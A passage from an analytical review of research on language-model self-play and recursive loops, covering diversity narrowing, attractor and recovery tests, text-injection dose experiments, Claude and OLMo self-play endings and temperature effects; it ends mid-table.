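Subject matter narrowed more clearly. Kong and colleagues used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, to estimate how many topics each ten-round stretch covered. The effective number of topics fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100. It fell in all 60 versions of the analysis, which varied the model's number of topics and random starting point, and still fell after correcting for length.

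Human comments on six Reddit questions were more varied than model conversations of the same length, 20,000 tokens per question. With 20 pieces of text per sample, the Vendi score was 0.56 for people and 0.25 for models, or about 11 and 5 effectively different pieces. Most of this gap was present from the beginning, since the human score rose by only 0.025 during the discussions and the models' score fell by only 0.015. The Reddit discussions also had more participants, and adjusting for their number reduced the gap from 0.31 to 0.23.

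Cross-run diversity stayed low throughout, but this is not evidence that the runs converged, because they began with nearly the same prompt. Within each model, runs tended to settle into persistent clusters. Some clusters recurred across runs and others belonged to a single run, but the cluster centres were only 0.16 apart on average. The models remained distinct from one another. A classifier trained on separate 200-round conversations identified the model behind a given round 93 percent of the time in the first 200 rounds and 99 percent in the last 200.

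Kong and colleagues contrast this narrowing with a vocabulary that kept growing, but their measure counts all the different words used so far, so it can never fall. They also report that new words appeared late in the runs at twice the rate expected if every word were drawn at random from the run's overall word frequencies. But a word used once in the real run has only a 63 percent chance of appearing in a run generated this way, which makes the expected rate too low. With typical word frequencies, this would account for nearly all of the difference.

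### Changing the memory, the decoding and the number of speakers

Kong and colleagues then tested 13 kinds of intervention, mostly in conversations of 200 rounds with three runs per model. The table shows the change in diversity relative to the standard setup, with ranges across models.

| Intervention | Within-run diversity | Cross-run diversity |
|---|---|---|
| No long-term memory | Lower | −0.18 |
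| Decoding that avoids recent content | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Unrelated text added every 30 rounds | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| One speaker | −0.07 to +0.05 | −0.28 to +0.22 |
| Five speakers | −0.08 to +0.08 | −0.19 to +0.02 |
| Ten speakers (30 rounds only) | −0.04 to −0.02 | −0.19 to −0.11 |

None of the within-run changes in the table was statistically significant, but with only three runs per model, the study could easily have missed a useful effect. For GPT-4-mini, within-run diversity was about 0.12 in the standard setup, with standard errors of about 0.04, so an intervention had to raise diversity by roughly two thirds to be detectable. An instruction to avoid repetition raised it by 0.09, but this increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

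The memory result is the most relevant to feedback. If older messages drove the narrowing, removing them should have increased diversity within each run, but it did not. The runs became more alike, so long-term memory may help preserve early differences between runs. This test used only GPT-4-mini, and the speakers could still see recent messages.

The altered decoding penalized words that would make a reply resemble recent messages. It also always chose the highest-scoring word, whereas the standard setup sampled at random. This loss of randomness may explain why the runs became more alike, so a fair test would keep the sampling and add only the penalty.

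The single speaker, which read only its own earlier output, also moved away from its starting point and then slowed down. Levelling off can therefore happen without two speakers amplifying each other.

Temperature had the largest effect on wording. For Phi-4, raising it from 0 to 2 multiplied the number of different words by 36, but within-run diversity fell from 0.15 to 0.02. At temperature 2, much of the output was gibberish. Long stretches of gibberish probably have similar embeddings whatever words they contain, so the low diversity here reflects a loss of meaning rather than convergence on a shared meaning.

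### When falling entropy is evidence of self-reinforcement

A fall in variety within a run, after correcting for length, is evidence against a random walk with steps of constant size, but it does not establish that repetition caused more repetition. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) includes a proof that repetition can occur without feedback. In the proof, a model draws every answer from a fixed distribution q, regardless of its earlier answers. Two answers then match with probability Σ q(y)², which is at least e^(−H), where H is the entropy of q in natural units. If one answer has a probability of 90 percent and another has 10 percent, two draws match 82 percent of the time.

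In such a model, the chance of repeating the previous answer stays constant, but the chance of repeating some earlier answer rises as earlier answers accumulate. With ten equally likely options, the chance of repeating an earlier answer is 10 percent for the second answer and 61 percent for the tenth. A rising count of repeated messages is therefore not evidence of feedback either.

Loops can also begin by chance. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, two models without chat training took turns continuing each other's text, with each reply limited to 50 tokens. Of the 50 conversations, 35 became repetitive within 25 turns, some early and others in the last few turns, and the repetition typically lasted until the end. As in the earlier example of farewells, a constant chance of starting a loop on each turn, here 4.7 percent, would produce this total without any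 prior drift toward repetition. Feedback may still keep the loops going once they start.

Kong and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that feedback drives the narrowing. First, only 17 percent of the words that were rare in the first 40 rounds still occurred in the last ten of 200 rounds, compared with 92 percent of the common words. But a word used about once every 40 rounds has only a 22 percent chance of appearing in any ten rounds, so a fixed vocabulary would give a similar result.

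Second, late text was easier to compress when the compression program also had the run's own history than when it had the history of another run of the same model. Random walks from a shared start would produce this too, because each run's history becomes less useful for compressing the others' text as the runs move apart.

The third kind of evidence comes from components inside Llama 3 8B called induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed them. In 61 percent of 759 cases, the token that had most often followed the current one was the model's top prediction. Induction heads are a plausible mechanism for self-reinforcement, but grammar or topic may also make that token likely. The heads' attention to these continuations grew only modestly over the conversation (p = 0.04).

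A direct test would measure the variety of a model's possible next replies, separately from what it has already said. A researcher could sample 20 replies from the same history and calculate the Vendi score of equal-length excerpts from them. Repeating this with a more varied history of the same length would show whether repetition in the history reduces the variety of the replies.

Such a reduction could still be carryover, which fades. The repetition is self-reinforcing only if extra overlap between earlier messages causes a larger increase in overlap between later ones.

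## Recovery: disturbing a conversation and watching whether it returns

By definition, an attractor pulls a conversation back after a small disturbance. To test for this, a researcher has to push a settled conversation out of its state and follow it for several turns. The researcher can't test it using endpoints or measures of variety from undisturbed conversations.

### What happens to a displacement

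Suppose a researcher makes two copies of a conversation and moves one by a distance d. Each turn multiplies the average gap between them by φ, as it does for conversations with different openings, so the average gap after k turns is d × φᵏ. The table shows this gap for d = 2.

| Kind of change | Average gap after 5 turns | Average gap after 15 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk or steady push (φ = 1) | 2 | 2 |
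| Mean reversion (φ = 0.8) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Self-reinforcement (φ = 1.1) | 3.2 | 8.4 |

A displacement that lasts is not evidence of self-reinforcement, because a random walk also keeps it. The gap has to grow.

Recovery time is the number of turns the gap takes to halve. It is about 3 turns when φ = 0.8 and 14 turns when φ = 0.95. At φ = 0.95, 60 percent of the gap remains after ten turns, so a researcher who stopped measuring then might think the change was permanent.

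When there are two attractors, the size of the disturbance matters too. In the earlier example with attractors at 5 and −5, a conversation that has settled at 5 and is moved to 3 gets back above 4.5 in two turns. From 1 it takes five turns, because the pull is weak near the boundary at zero. From −1 it goes to −5 and stays there. The smallest disturbance that causes lasting escape is therefore just over 5. With noise, the same disturbance can cause escape in some runs but not others, so researchers usually estimate the size at which half the runs escape.

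A conversation's state may also depend on its history. To test this, a researcher could strengthen an instruction in steps, for example from slightly warm to very warm, and then weaken it in the same steps. If the conversation is warmer on the way down than on the way up at the same strength, history matters. Slow recovery can produce the same difference, so each step has to last several times as long as recovery takes.

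### Forking a conversation

The most direct protocol compares copies that share everything up to the disturbance:

1. Run a conversation until the measured value has levelled off, then save the transcript.
2. Make perhaps 40 copies. In half of them, replace the next message with the disturbance. In the other half, let the model write that message as usual.
3. Continue every copy with a new seed, and let both speakers respond freely.
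4. At each turn, calculate the average gap between the disturbed and undisturbed copies, as well as the spread within each group.
5. Repeat this with other conversations and with disturbances of different sizes.

A third group should receive an ordinary message of the same length from another run, since any interruption might have an effect. Goal reminders can be tested the same way, as disturbances meant to move a conversation back toward its task.

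The undisturbed copies are essential because they also change state by chance. If they disagree with one another 35 percent of the time, a disturbance that produces 35 percent disagreement has had no detectable effect. In a random walk with noise of 0.5 per turn, using 20 copies per group would give a standard error of 0.5 for the gap after ten turns, which is small enough to distinguish a lasting gap of 2 from a full recovery.

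Forking also reduces chance differences between runs. Runs restarted from the opening have already drifted apart by the time of the disturbance. For a random walk disturbed at turn 15 and measured at turn 30, restarting requires about twice as many runs for the same precision.

### A disturbance that stays in the transcript

In an ordinary conversation, the message that caused the disturbance remains in the input for every later turn. Later messages may sound as they did before it, but the full state is different, and the conversation may respond differently to the next disturbance. Sending the same disturbance again after the apparent recovery can test this. If it moves the conversation farther than it did the first time, the earlier state did not fully return.

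The opposite error is also possible, because a mean-reverting conversation can stay displaced without having escaped to another attractor. Suppose the message left in the transcript adds 0.2 to every later step. With φ = 0.8, the resting level rises by 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1, so the conversation reverts to that higher level.

A researcher can separate these cases by waiting several turns and then deleting the message that disturbed the conversation. If the conversation then returns to its old level, the message was keeping it from returning. If it doesn't, the later replies may be enough to sustain the new state. Those replies may also repeat the disturbance in other words, so the researcher should try replacing them as well.

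### Injecting text into 30-step loops

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured how much injected text it takes to move a loop and whether the loop stays moved. The main model was GPT-4o mini at temperature 0.8, and most of the disturbance experiments ran for 30 steps. They used three rules for turning each output into the next input:

- **Append:** the model continues a text, and each output is added to the end.
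- **Replace:** each output becomes the entire next input. In one version the model paraphrases it, and in another it summarizes the text and states the opposite.
- **Dialog:** a curious user and a helpful assistant take turns, and each message is added to the transcript.

The main experiment used the append rule. At step 15, a dose of 20 to 400 tokens of injected text replaced the model's output. The text came from late in another append run that had started from a different type of opening. It was a plausible continuation of other text and contained no instructions to the model, though Kaplanski calls it "adversarial". Each dose had 200 runs, from 50 openings.

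Kaplanski classified the state of a run by embedding the last 4,000 characters of its text, reducing the embedding to ten dimensions and sorting the results into 12 clusters. "Raw switching" means that a disturbed run ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed run with the same opening. "Persistent escape" means that a run changed cluster at the injection and was still in the new cluster at the end.

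| Injected tokens | Raw switching | Above the chance floor | Persistent escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 points | 7.0% |
| 80 | 57.5% | 22.8 points | 3.5% |
| 120 | 63.0% | 28.3 points | 9.0% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 16.0% |

Two undisturbed runs from the same opening ended in different clusters 34.7 percent of the time, which is the chance floor. Kaplanski's interval of 31.0 to 38.6 percent is too narrow because it assumes that the 600 comparisons are independent. They come from only 200 undisturbed runs and count each pair twice, once in each order. Even so, the effect at the higher doses is much too large to be due to chance.

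Half the runs switched after an injection of about 40 tokens, or roughly two sentences. Three methods gave estimates of 36, 41 and 52 tokens, but the 95 percent interval for the 52-token estimate runs from 8.5 to 242, partly because the openings came from only five families. More than two thirds of the switching at 40 tokens would have happened without any injection, so the threshold makes the injection's effect look larger than it is.

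Subtracting the floor understates the largest effect. Since 35 percent of pairs would have differed anyway, the injection could change the outcome only for the other 65 percent. At 400 tokens, it changed the outcome for about half of those pairs (32.3 of the 65.3 percent).

The text's content mattered more than its length. In a smaller experiment with the same rule, off-topic paragraphs produced 22 to 26 percent switching at every dose from 20 to 400 tokens, while text from another run raised switching from 26 percent to roughly 50 percent over the same range. The off-topic results are below the main experiment's 34.7 percent floor, which suggests that the floor differs between experiments and has to be measured in each one. In a repeat with GPT-4.1 nano, text from another run again produced more switching (38 percent) than random words did (18 percent), but the full dose curve was not measured.

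### What persistent escape leaves out

At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster at the injection. By the end, 32 of these were still in the new cluster, 13 had returned to the old one, and 24 were in neither. So most of the visible jumps did not lead to a stable new state that matched the injected text, but few runs returned to their original state.

These rates depend on how finely the clusters divide the texts. Persistent escape at 400 tokens was 10 percent with four clusters and 39.5 percent with a method that sets the number of clusters automatically. With 12 clusters, the rate was 27 percent when Kaplanski classified only the latest output instead of the last 4,000 characters.

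The measure also excludes the pattern that self-reinforcement would produce, in which a small disturbance grows over ten turns. Such a disturbance may cause no visible jump at first, so it would not count as persistent escape however far the run moved later. Raw switching could show the final difference, but not whether the gap grew along the way.

Kaplanski plots distance from the pre-injection state over time, and in the append loops the effect built up over several steps. The measurement window alone could produce this buildup, because it covers the last six or seven outputs and even an immediate change in the model's writing takes several steps to fill it. A better test for growth would plot the gap between disturbed and undisturbed runs, measuring one output at a time.

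### Clipped and full histories

In the main experiment, the append loop kept only the last 12,000 characters of its history. Kaplanski also ran a version that kept everything. After a 400-token injection, 36 percent of runs with the clipped history jumped and ended outside their original cluster, compared with 53 percent of runs with the full history. The share rose to 79 percent at 1,500 tokens, which Kaplanski tested only with the full history. Kaplanski concludes that the clipped loop recovers because it loses the injected text within 10 to 15 steps.

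The published figures are inconsistent with this explanation, at least for the 400-token injection. Each output has about 600 characters, so the 14 outputs after the injection add about 8,400. That leaves room for 3,600 earlier characters, and the injection takes up only about 1,600, so it was still in the input at the end of the run. The clip had removed the opening and the early outputs.

The two versions also differ before clipping could have had any effect. At the injection, 34.5 percent of the clipped runs changed cluster, compared with 68 percent of the full-history runs. Yet the text was still shorter than 12,000 characters at that point, so both loops had the same kind of input. The likeliest reason is that the cluster boundaries differed between analyses. (The 36 percent figure for the clipped loop must also come from a different clustering, because it is higher than the share of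 runs that jumped at all.)

Among the runs that jumped, 81 percent ended outside their original cluster with the clipped history, compared with 78 percent with the full history. The shares that stayed in the new cluster were 46 and 43 percent. These data don't show that clipping helped the loop recover.

Larger doses made a jump more likely but had little effect on what happened next. At doses from 200 to 3,000 tokens, 76 to 84 percent of the runs that jumped ended outside their original cluster. The jumps are partly an artifact of the measurement, because the 4,000-character window includes the injected text. From about 1,000 tokens, the injected text fills the window, so a jump doesn't measure the model's response. Kaplanski's estimate that lasting escape takes about 400 tokens may therefore depend largely on the size of the window.

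The final measurements don't have this problem, because by then the window contains only text the model wrote after the injection. They need their own chance floor, which is the share of undisturbed runs that leave their step-14 cluster by step 29. The 34.7 percent floor comes from comparing two separate runs, so it can't be used here.

Kaplanski continued the full-history runs with the three largest doses for another 50 steps. The share of runs still in the cluster they had jumped to rose from 51 to 53 percent with the 1,500-token dose, from 31 to 46 percent with 2,000 tokens, and from 40 to 46 percent with 3,000. The runs showed no sign of a slow return, though the injected text remained in the input throughout.

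### Text that stays and text that disappears

Another experiment comes closer to distinguishing a brief disturbance from a lasting one. In one condition, the injected text replaced the model's output, as before. In the other, the model received the injected text for one step, and only its own reply went into the next input. Each condition had 50 runs.

| Loop | Injected tokens | Switching when the text entered the next input | Switching when the model saw it once |
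|---|---|---|---|
| Append | 80 | 54% | 40% |
| Append | 200 | 70% | 36% |
| Replace, paraphrase | 80 | 92% | 32% |
| Replace, paraphrase | 200 | 98% | 18% |
| Replace, summarize and negate | 80 | 90% | 18% |
| Replace, summarize and negate | 200 | 92% | 12% |

In the append loop, showing the injected text once produced about as much switching as the chance floor in the main experiment. This suggests that the text's effect depended on it staying in the input. However, the model saw the text at the start of its input, but a continuation probably depends most on the end. Showing the text at the end and deleting it one step later would remove this difference in position.

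The high rates are unsurprising for the replace loops, because the injected text became the entire next input and in effect restarted the loop from a different opening. Kaplanski therefore warns against treating the result as a sign of weak attractors. It still provides some evidence about basins. If a single attractor drew in texts from all openings, the loops should have returned to it, but after 14 more steps more than 90 percent were still in a different cluster from their undisturbed partners.

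When the model saw the text only once, switching was lower in the replace loops than in the append loop. Kaplanski suggests that the replace loops erase the trace of the text faster. But these loops may also have less switching by chance, since two runs that paraphrase the same sentence should stay close together. The table can't settle the question because the experiment's controls, which have a switching rate of exactly zero, don't measure how much separate undisturbed runs differ by chance.

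Recovery tests are easier to interpret when new text replaces old text, because a disturbance then survives only if later outputs preserve it. When the old text stays, a failure to recover may just mean that the model is still responding to the disturbance. Ordinary self-play keeps the old text, so its recovery tests need the extra condition in which the researcher deletes the disturbance.

The dialog loop most resembles self-play, but its results are the hardest to interpret. An off-topic passage replaced one of the user's messages. The switching rate was 62 percent with a 5-token passage, 70 percent with 20 tokens and 58 percent with 400. Since longer passages did not consistently cause more switching, dialogs could be very sensitive to disturbance, or undisturbed dialogs could also end in different clusters most of the time. The results can't distinguish between these explanations because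 there is no baseline switching rate for undisturbed dialogs.

Later injections had less effect. For 80-token injections, the switching rate was 72 percent at step 5, 78 percent at step 15 and 52 percent at step 25. Kaplanski interprets this as the dialog becoming harder to redirect. But a run disturbed at step 25 had only four more steps in which to diverge, compared with 24 for a run disturbed at step 5. Measuring every run the same number of steps after its disturbance would separate the two explanations.

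### Editing a paraphrase loop in every round

Wang and colleagues tried to break the two-step cycle in their paraphrase loops by changing 5 percent of the text at the end of every round. Periodicity, which is higher when each version resembles the one two steps earlier, was 0.77 without edits. It fell to 0.73 when they replaced words with synonyms, 0.66 when they inserted or deleted words at random, and 0.62 when they swapped words. They conclude that small changes in wording do not break the cycle and that larger structural changes are needed.

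The edits themselves may account for much of this fall. Two otherwise identical versions will differ by roughly 10 percent if each receives its own random insertions or deletions in 5 percent of the text, and the observed fall was 11 points. A swap moves two words at once, which could explain why it lowered the score further. This explanation assumes that Wang and colleagues compared the versions after editing them. If they compared the model's outputs before the edits, the fall would reflect only the changes that carried through to later paraphrases.

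Edits in every round also don't test recovery, because the loop never runs undisturbed. They act like added noise. In the mean-reverting example with φ = 0.8, doubling the noise doubles the spread around the resting level, from 0.83 to 1.67, but doesn't change the pull. A lower periodicity score could likewise reflect a noisier cycle rather than a weaker pull toward it. The experiment does show that the cycle partly survives continual disturbance.

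A recovery test would edit the text once, perhaps after round 7, and compare the remaining rounds with those of an unedited copy. It should compare each later version with both forms in the original cycle, because periodicity alone can't show whether the loop has returned to that cycle. The loop might settle into a new cycle with different wording and still have a high periodicity score. It might also return to the old cycle one step out of phase, so that the wording of the even-numbered versions now appears in the odd-numbered ones.

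### When a speaker points out the loop

Sometimes the disturbance comes from one of the speakers. In one conversation, Grok and Claude Sonnet invented a color called "synchroil", wrote a covenant to honor it and performed a "rite of encoding". Sonnet then wrote that the conversation showed "signs of pattern-lock" and the two were repeating and amplifying their own outputs. It suggested that it might be better to end the exchange than to continue until the idea lost its force. Grok agreed, in the same ceremonial style. The conversation still ended in near-silence, with the message "Synchroil rests" and rows of symbols.

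This single exchange is not enough to show that a model can recognize a loop without being able to leave it. There were no undisturbed copies for comparison, so nobody knows how it would have ended without Sonnet's comment. The comment was also a weak disturbance, because it used the conversation's own vocabulary and left the earlier messages in place. And since Sonnet had proposed ending the exchange, both models may have gone nearly silent partly because they were acting on that proposal.

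A researcher could test this properly by forking the conversation just before the comment. One group of copies would keep Sonnet's message, a second would let Sonnet write a new one, and a third would receive a plain message that points out the repetition and introduces a new topic. If all three groups ended in near-silence equally often, pointing out the loop would have made no detectable difference. If only the third group avoided near-silence, the researcher could vary the message to find out whether the plain style or the new topic made the difference.

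## What shifts the endpoint: model, training, sampling and prompts

Both recovery and the endpoint of an undisturbed conversation depend on the setup. Researchers have compared models, training stages, temperatures and prompts, mostly in conversations of 20 to 30 turns. If conversations that differ in one of these variables are at different levels at turn 30, the variable may have changed the level they approach, or only how fast they approach it or how widely separate runs scatter around it.

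### Level, speed and spread

For a mean-reverting conversation, these effects are easier to separate after rewriting the recurrence as

x(t+1) = L + φ(x(t) − L) + noise

where L is the resting level, previously written as c/(1 − φ). In the table, every conversation starts at 0, and each row after the first changes one number.

| Setup | Average at turn 10 | Average at turn 30 | Average at turn 100 | Spread at turn 30 |
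|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 5, φ = 0.8, noise 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Lower level (L = 3) | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Weaker pull (φ = 0.95) | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| More noise (1.0) | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.7 |

At turn 30, the weaker pull looks like a lower level, because the average has reached only 3.9. Researchers limited to 30 turns can still distinguish the two by checking whether the average has stopped moving. With the weaker pull, the average rises by another 0.3 between turns 25 and 30, while with the lower level it is already flat.

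### Claude models with no assigned topic

Anthropic compared several of its models in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. For each model, the company ran 200 self-play conversations of 30 turns, using different phrasings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context" as the opening instruction.

Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4. It dominated 72 percent of Sonnet 4's conversations, but fewer than 5 percent of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself (50 percent), Opus 4.6 the performative side of the exchange (46 percent), and Mythos Preview its uncertainty about its own experience (50 percent).

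With 200 conversations, a share of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance can't explain a fall from 72 percent to below 5. The topic labels might explain some of the fall. In the sample transcripts, Opus 4 opens by asking what kind of "consciousness or experience" the other instance has, and Mythos Preview opens by asking "What's your experience like right now?" If each conversation gets only one main topic, conversations with similar openings like these could be labeled differently, one as consciousness and the other as uncertainty.

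Ko and Geiping's debates independently support the result for Haiku, which again commented on the conversation more than any other model did. Since the habit appears in both free conversation and assigned debates, it probably comes from the model rather than from either prompt.

The endings also differed. The spiritual bliss ending, which Anthropic describes here as long sequences of capitalized affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, occurred in 32 percent of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none with models from the 4.5 generation onward. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 most often ended by exchanging single emoji (66 percent of conversations for Sonnet and 57 percent for Opus). In 55 percent of Mythos Preview's conversations, the two instances still wrote coherently at the end but repeatedly discussed their inability to finish.

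*Worldviews in Large Language Models*, however, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did reach bliss in self-play. It did so within the first 30 messages, so the length of the dialogues can't explain the disagreement. The two studies used different instructions, opening messages and definitions of bliss. The highest phase on the *Worldviews* scale, symbolic compression, could include the sparse emoji exchanges that Anthropic counts as a separate ending. Classifying both sets of transcripts with both definitions would show how much of the disagreement comes from the definitions.

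The share of conversations that end in a given state can also depend on how quickly they enter it. If Opus 4.1's conversations entered the bliss state at a constant rate and never left, a rate of 1.3 percent per turn would produce the 32 percent at turn 30 and 72 percent by turn 100. A second model that entered the state half as often per turn would have a share of 17 percent at turn 30, although all of its conversations would eventually end there too.

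Emoji counts reflect both the type of ending and how it looks on the page. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, Mythos Preview 37 and Opus 4.5 0.2. A low average doesn't rule out an ending in emoji, because a conversation that ends in ten messages of one emoji each adds only ten to the count.

Some similarities between these endings may come from the setup. Repeated farewells, single emoji and circular talk about finishing might all happen when neither speaker can leave. When Anthropic let instances of Opus 4 end the conversation, the instances did so after about 7 turns. Repeating the comparison while letting the models leave would show which differences between them remain.

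Another of Anthropic's tests suggests that a conversation can contract without two models amplifying each other. The user repeatedly sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi". The model commented on the pattern for roughly seven turns, then started something like a serial story or a newsletter and made it more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi". The user's messages never changed, so the change must have come from the model's response to the growing transcript. Earlier models reacted differently in informal single trials. Claude Sonnet 3.5 said it would stop responding and then did, Opus 4 gave a fact about each number, and Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies.

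The tables of contents in Anthropic's later cards for Claude Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, published between May and September 2026, list no test of open-ended self-play. It is therefore unclear whether Mythos Preview's circular farewells continued in its successors.

### Models from other companies

In February 2026, a researcher posted similar experiments with models from several companies on an online forum. Each model received the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and talked to itself for 30 turns from each of five openings, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want". GPT-5.2 designed systems and wrote numbered revisions of its own documents. Grok 4.1 Fast ended up writing strings of scientific and mystical jargon. Claude Opus 4.5 discussed self-awareness, said goodbye and exchanged blank messages, but the researcher found that it got stuck less than the other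 models.

The researcher judged each model's endpoint to be roughly consistent across the five openings. But all five openings invite the models to talk freely, so they test only small changes of wording. One reader suspected that the permissive tone encouraged spiritual and effusive endings, and suggested a more clinical opening that describes the exchange as a test. The study also appears to have run only one conversation per opening, so it can't separate the effect of the opening from chance.

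A different system prompt may also have affected the comparison with Claude Opus 4.5. A reader noticed that the two Opus instances seemed to know immediately that they were both AI systems, which the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" would not tell them. The published code contained another system prompt, which was switched off, and the reader suspected that the Opus conversations had used it. The researcher did not address this in the reply, but quoted Opus 4.5 as writing that "the setup described it as a conversation between two AI instances". If the reader was right, the different prompt may be why Opus got stuck less.

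The last turn isn't always an endpoint, either. In one conversation, an Opus instance claimed to have been a human facilitator all along, and the researcher treated this as a possible attractor. The same reader pointed out that the 30-turn limit cut the conversation off after the other instance replied with a question, so the claim may have been a passing confusion.

Another reader measured repetition by compressing each file of conversations with Brotli, a compression program. Repetitive text shrinks more, so a high ratio of original to compressed size indicates repetition. The files for Claude Opus, GPT-5.2 and Grok had ratios of about 11 to 15. The file for Trinity Large, an open model that often repeated itself word for word, had the highest ratio, 57.

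The mixed-play files had ratios of only 3.2 to 3.8, which seems to show that a different partner prevents repetition. However, no file had a ratio between 3.8 and 9.3. Ordinary English prose typically has a ratio of 3 or 4, so a ratio near 10 is surprisingly high for self-play conversations that read as coherent and varied. The self-play files may store some text more than once, or they may contain more conversations with the same prompts. Extracting the messages and compressing samples of equal length would avoid both problems. (The file for Llama 3.3 8B had a ratio of 1.2, which suggests that it was nearly empty.)

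### Checkpoints from one training run

Comparing finished models can't show which part of training produced their habits, so the researcher turned to OLMo, a family of open models whose developer also releases checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). After learning to continue text, these models go through three further stages. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for good results, such as correct solutions to problems.

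After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3.1 Instruct got stuck repeating stock phrases between turns 2 and 11. In one conversation, one instance kept writing that it had no personal desires, and the other kept thanking it for its understanding. Each speaker was repeating itself, so what the researcher calls a two-step cycle appears only when their turns are combined into one series. After preference training, the same model produced programming tutorials and a fantasy story with an advancing plot.

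The reasoning version, OLMo 3 Think, showed a similar change. Early in fine-tuning, at step 1,000, it repeated lists of safety policies with a growing chain of postscripts. At step 6,000, all five conversations repeated whole paragraphs word for word. Early in reinforcement learning, at steps 50 and 500, conversations covered physics, gene editing and bioluminescent squid. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations ended in short messages about listening, waiting and being present, which the researcher calls "zen".

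Five conversations per checkpoint are enough to show the largest of these changes, but not the smaller ones. The released reasoning model's five conversations appear to have had only two zen endings, plus one sycophantic, one substantive and one in a mixture of languages. If the true rate of zen endings had not changed, a difference of four to two or larger would still occur about half the time. The researcher concluded that the released OLMo models have no single clear attractor.

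The compression ratios also point to less repetition after fine-tuning. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think, files from the fine-tuning stage had ratios between 17 and 54, compared with 16 after preference training. For the older OLMo 2, the ratio fell from 20 to 17 and then to 15 in the finished model. The heavy repetition of the fine-tuning stage did not return during reinforcement learning. The files for steps 100, 400 and 750 of OLMo 3 Think had ratios of 15, 15 and 17, and the released model's ratio was also 17.

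The ratios don't support a ranking of checkpoints within fine-tuning. The three files from step 6,000, which the researcher describes as a low point, averaged 33, and the four from step 1,000 averaged 34. The step 1,000 files ranged from 17 to 54, so either repeated runs of one checkpoint vary widely or the settings changed between runs. A single file from any other checkpoint could be just as unrepresentative. In a smaller version of the model, with one file per checkpoint, the ratio tended to rise during fine-tuning, from 22 at step 1,000 to 46 at step 43,000. The rank correlation between step and ratio was 0.89 over six checkpoints, and a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time.

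The researcher tentatively suggests that a long conversation takes a model far from the situations it was trained for, so it returns to its behavior from before fine-tuning. The token-by-token repetition at early checkpoints fits this theory. The content of the loops fits less well, because fine-tuning teaches models to offer assistance and deny having personal desires. Alternatively, fine-tuning may make a few phrases so probable that they easily start a loop, after which each copy makes the next more likely. Measuring how probable those phrases are in a fresh conversation, before any repetition, would help separate the two explanations. The original model without fine-tuning would be an obvious control.

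### Temperature and memory length

Temperature affects how conversations enter loops as well as how they leave them. Suppose one token in each message determines whether a conversation starts exchanging farewells, and the probability that it does is 5 percent at temperature 1. Once farewells have begun, another token determines whether they stop, with a probability of 1 percent at the same temperature. Rescaling these probabilities for other temperatures gives the following results.

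| Temperature | Chance of starting farewells, per turn | Chance of stopping, per turn | Share in farewells at turn 30 | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.01% | 8% | 96% |
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 70% | 83% |
| 2 | 19% | 9% | 67% | 67% |

At turn 30, the lowest temperature seems to protect conversations from farewells, but in the long run it traps the largest share of conversations in farewell loops. A researcher who measured only one turn could therefore report that low temperature prevents loops or that it causes them, depending on which turn they chose. Real messages involve hundreds of random choices instead of one, so the size of the effect will differ, but short-run and long-run results can still diverge.

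One reader of the forum experiments had a much smaller model, SmolLM-135M (135 million parameters), continue its own text for 100,000 tokens at various temperatures and context lengths. At temperature 0.5, the text wandered and repeatedly escaped from repetition when the context was 64 tokens long. With 128 tokens, the text's entropy stayed at an intermediate level for about 45,000 steps before dropping further. With 256 tokens, entropy fell almost to zero within 15,000 steps and never recovered.

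All three runs used the same temperature, so memory length must have made the difference, unless it was chance. Memory length plausibly matters because a longer window holds more repetitions. A window of 64 tokens holds about six copies of a ten-token phrase, and a window of 256 holds about 25. As in the experiments with repeated sentences, more copies would make the next one more likely. The reader concluded that every model eventually collapses without human input and that only the time scale varies. One tiny model that continues text without taking turns is weak evidence for such a general claim, and the 64-token run had not collapsed by the end.

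In the paraphrase loops of Wang and colleagues, the two-step cycle survived higher temperatures, but each round kept the most probable of ten candidates, which would have hidden much of temperature's effect. If a higher temperature reduced the chance of the most probable paraphrase from 30 to 10 percent, that paraphrase would still appear in 65 percent of the sets of ten, down from 97 percent, so the loop would follow its usual course in most rounds. A fairer test would generate only one candidate per round at each temperature.

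Very high temperatures can produce a new endpoint rather than a wider scatter around the old one. At temperature 2, the conversations that Kong and colleagues ran with Phi-4 turned largely into gibberish. At ordinary settings, the available results are compatible with temperature affecting mainly the speed and spread of drift. In *Mutation Without Variation*, runs at seven temperatures still ended at only 12 visual motifs. To test whether temperature also affects which endpoint a run reaches, a researcher would have to compare the share of runs ending at each motif across temperatures.

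### Forbidding a habit and assigning a topic

The forum experiments also tested whether a prompt could keep GPT-5.2 from designing systems. One intervention was a long system prompt that asked for natural conversation and prohibited, among other things, frameworks, numbered versions, code, heavy formatting and discussion of AI. The other was a request to talk about climbing. The experiments covered each intervention alone, both together, and neither.

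| | Without the prohibitions | With the prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
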